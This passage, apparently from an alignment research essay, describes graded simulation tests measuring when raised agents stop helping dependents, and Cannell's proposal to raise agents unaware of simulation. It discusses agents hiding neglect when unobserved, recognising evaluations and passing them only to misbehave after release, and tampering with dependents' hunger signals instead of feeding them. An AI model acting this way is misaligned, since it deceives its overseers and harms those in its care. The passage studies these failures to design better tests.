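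Balogh writes that a child could become more powerful by planning further ahead, having more actions available, knowing more, or having power over the mother or over witnesses. The experiments give the child stronger incentives and some power over the mother and witnesses, but no advantage in ability. In Yoshida and Man's simplest world, one agent already controls all the food. Neither experiment varies computing power, which would require raising some agents with larger networks or more planning time than the agents around them.

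### A graded test of care

A test can combine these pieces to find the point at which an agent stops caring for others. The tested agent grows up among equals and then becomes responsible for several dependents, who get hungry and can never return its help. The researcher raises the agent's power in steps and, at each step, varies how much it must give up to help. The main result is the break point, the largest sacrifice the agent still makes at least half the time.

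In the following example, help is again worth 3 points to a dependent, and the drive for approval is worth 1.5 points when somebody is watching:

| Situation | Expected loss from refusing | Break point with no drive | Wants approval from those present | Sympathy Reward, *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is equal | 4 | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| The agent controls the food | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Nobody can retaliate | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
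| The agent can also hide neglect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

If the researcher tests the agents only among equals, and only when helping takes 1 point from the helper, all three help. A drive's effect is the difference in break point between an agent that has it and a twin that doesn't. Here sympathy adds 1.5 points at every step, while the wish for approval adds nothing once the agent can hide. An agent that had learned pride might match the sympathetic one in the last row, but the unobserved-act test described earlier could tell them apart.

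Several details affect whether the result means anything:

1. The researcher should copy the grown agent before it gains any power. One copy climbs through all the steps, and the others go straight to one step each, which shows whether a gradual rise corrupts an agent that a sudden one does not.
2. The agents have to keep learning, and each step has to last. In one of Balogh's tests, a source that approved of everything gained influence over the child's judgement. At the four highest levels of influence, the veto began to allow neglect within 27 updates, but the child's wrong choices became noticeable only 129 to 535 updates later.
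3. The simulator should record the dependents' hunger directly, because a powerful agent may control what they report.
4. Dependents should be able to learn to feed themselves. If the researcher removes the agent at the end and measures how long they survive, an agent that kept them passive will score badly however much food it gave them.

The last step could be Cannell's final choice. By then the researcher would know how large a sacrifice it took for the agent to stop helping in less extreme situations.

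### Agents that recognise a test

A capable agent may behave well because it suspects someone is testing it. Current language models sometimes recognise evaluations, which makes their good behaviour harder to interpret.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested deters small crimes better than large ones. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20% chance that its world is a test, and that it would lose 100 points by failing. Its expected loss from misbehaving is 20 points, and its expected gain is 0.8 times the prize, so it behaves well if the prize is below 25 points. It could pass every test with a smaller prize and then misbehave for a larger one after its release.

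Cannell proposes raising agents that cannot suspect they are in a simulation. They would live in low-technology worlds with no concept of computers or simulations, and would take their world's physics for granted as people do theirs. He considers religion a greater danger, because an agent that expects a god to reward kindness has a selfish reason to be kind. His worlds would leave out divine judgement or base it on something unrelated to altruism, as in the Aztec belief in a special paradise for people who drowned.

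This restriction rules out much of what the previous section described. A caregiver that runs on a language model could mention simulations, because the model's training data describes them. The restriction also widens the gap between the tested agent and the one people would use. Cannell wants to test designs, and a design that passed would be trained again outside the simbox with access to modern knowledge, producing an agent with the same drives but a different upbringing.

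### Power that no simulation contains

Ruling a fantasy kingdom also differs greatly from being the most capable system on Earth. Cannell hopes to address this by testing agents at many levels of ability and working out how alignment changes as they become more capable. The break points could show such a trend. If a drive's effect shrinks with each step, its designers have good reason to abandon it. A constant effect is less informative, because real power may bring options that were missing at every step, such as copying oneself or changing what people want.

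Researchers could let the agent in the simulation alter its dependents' set points, so that they no longer feel hungry when they are starving. An agent with only Sympathy Reward might well do this instead of feeding them, since it would end their distress with less effort.
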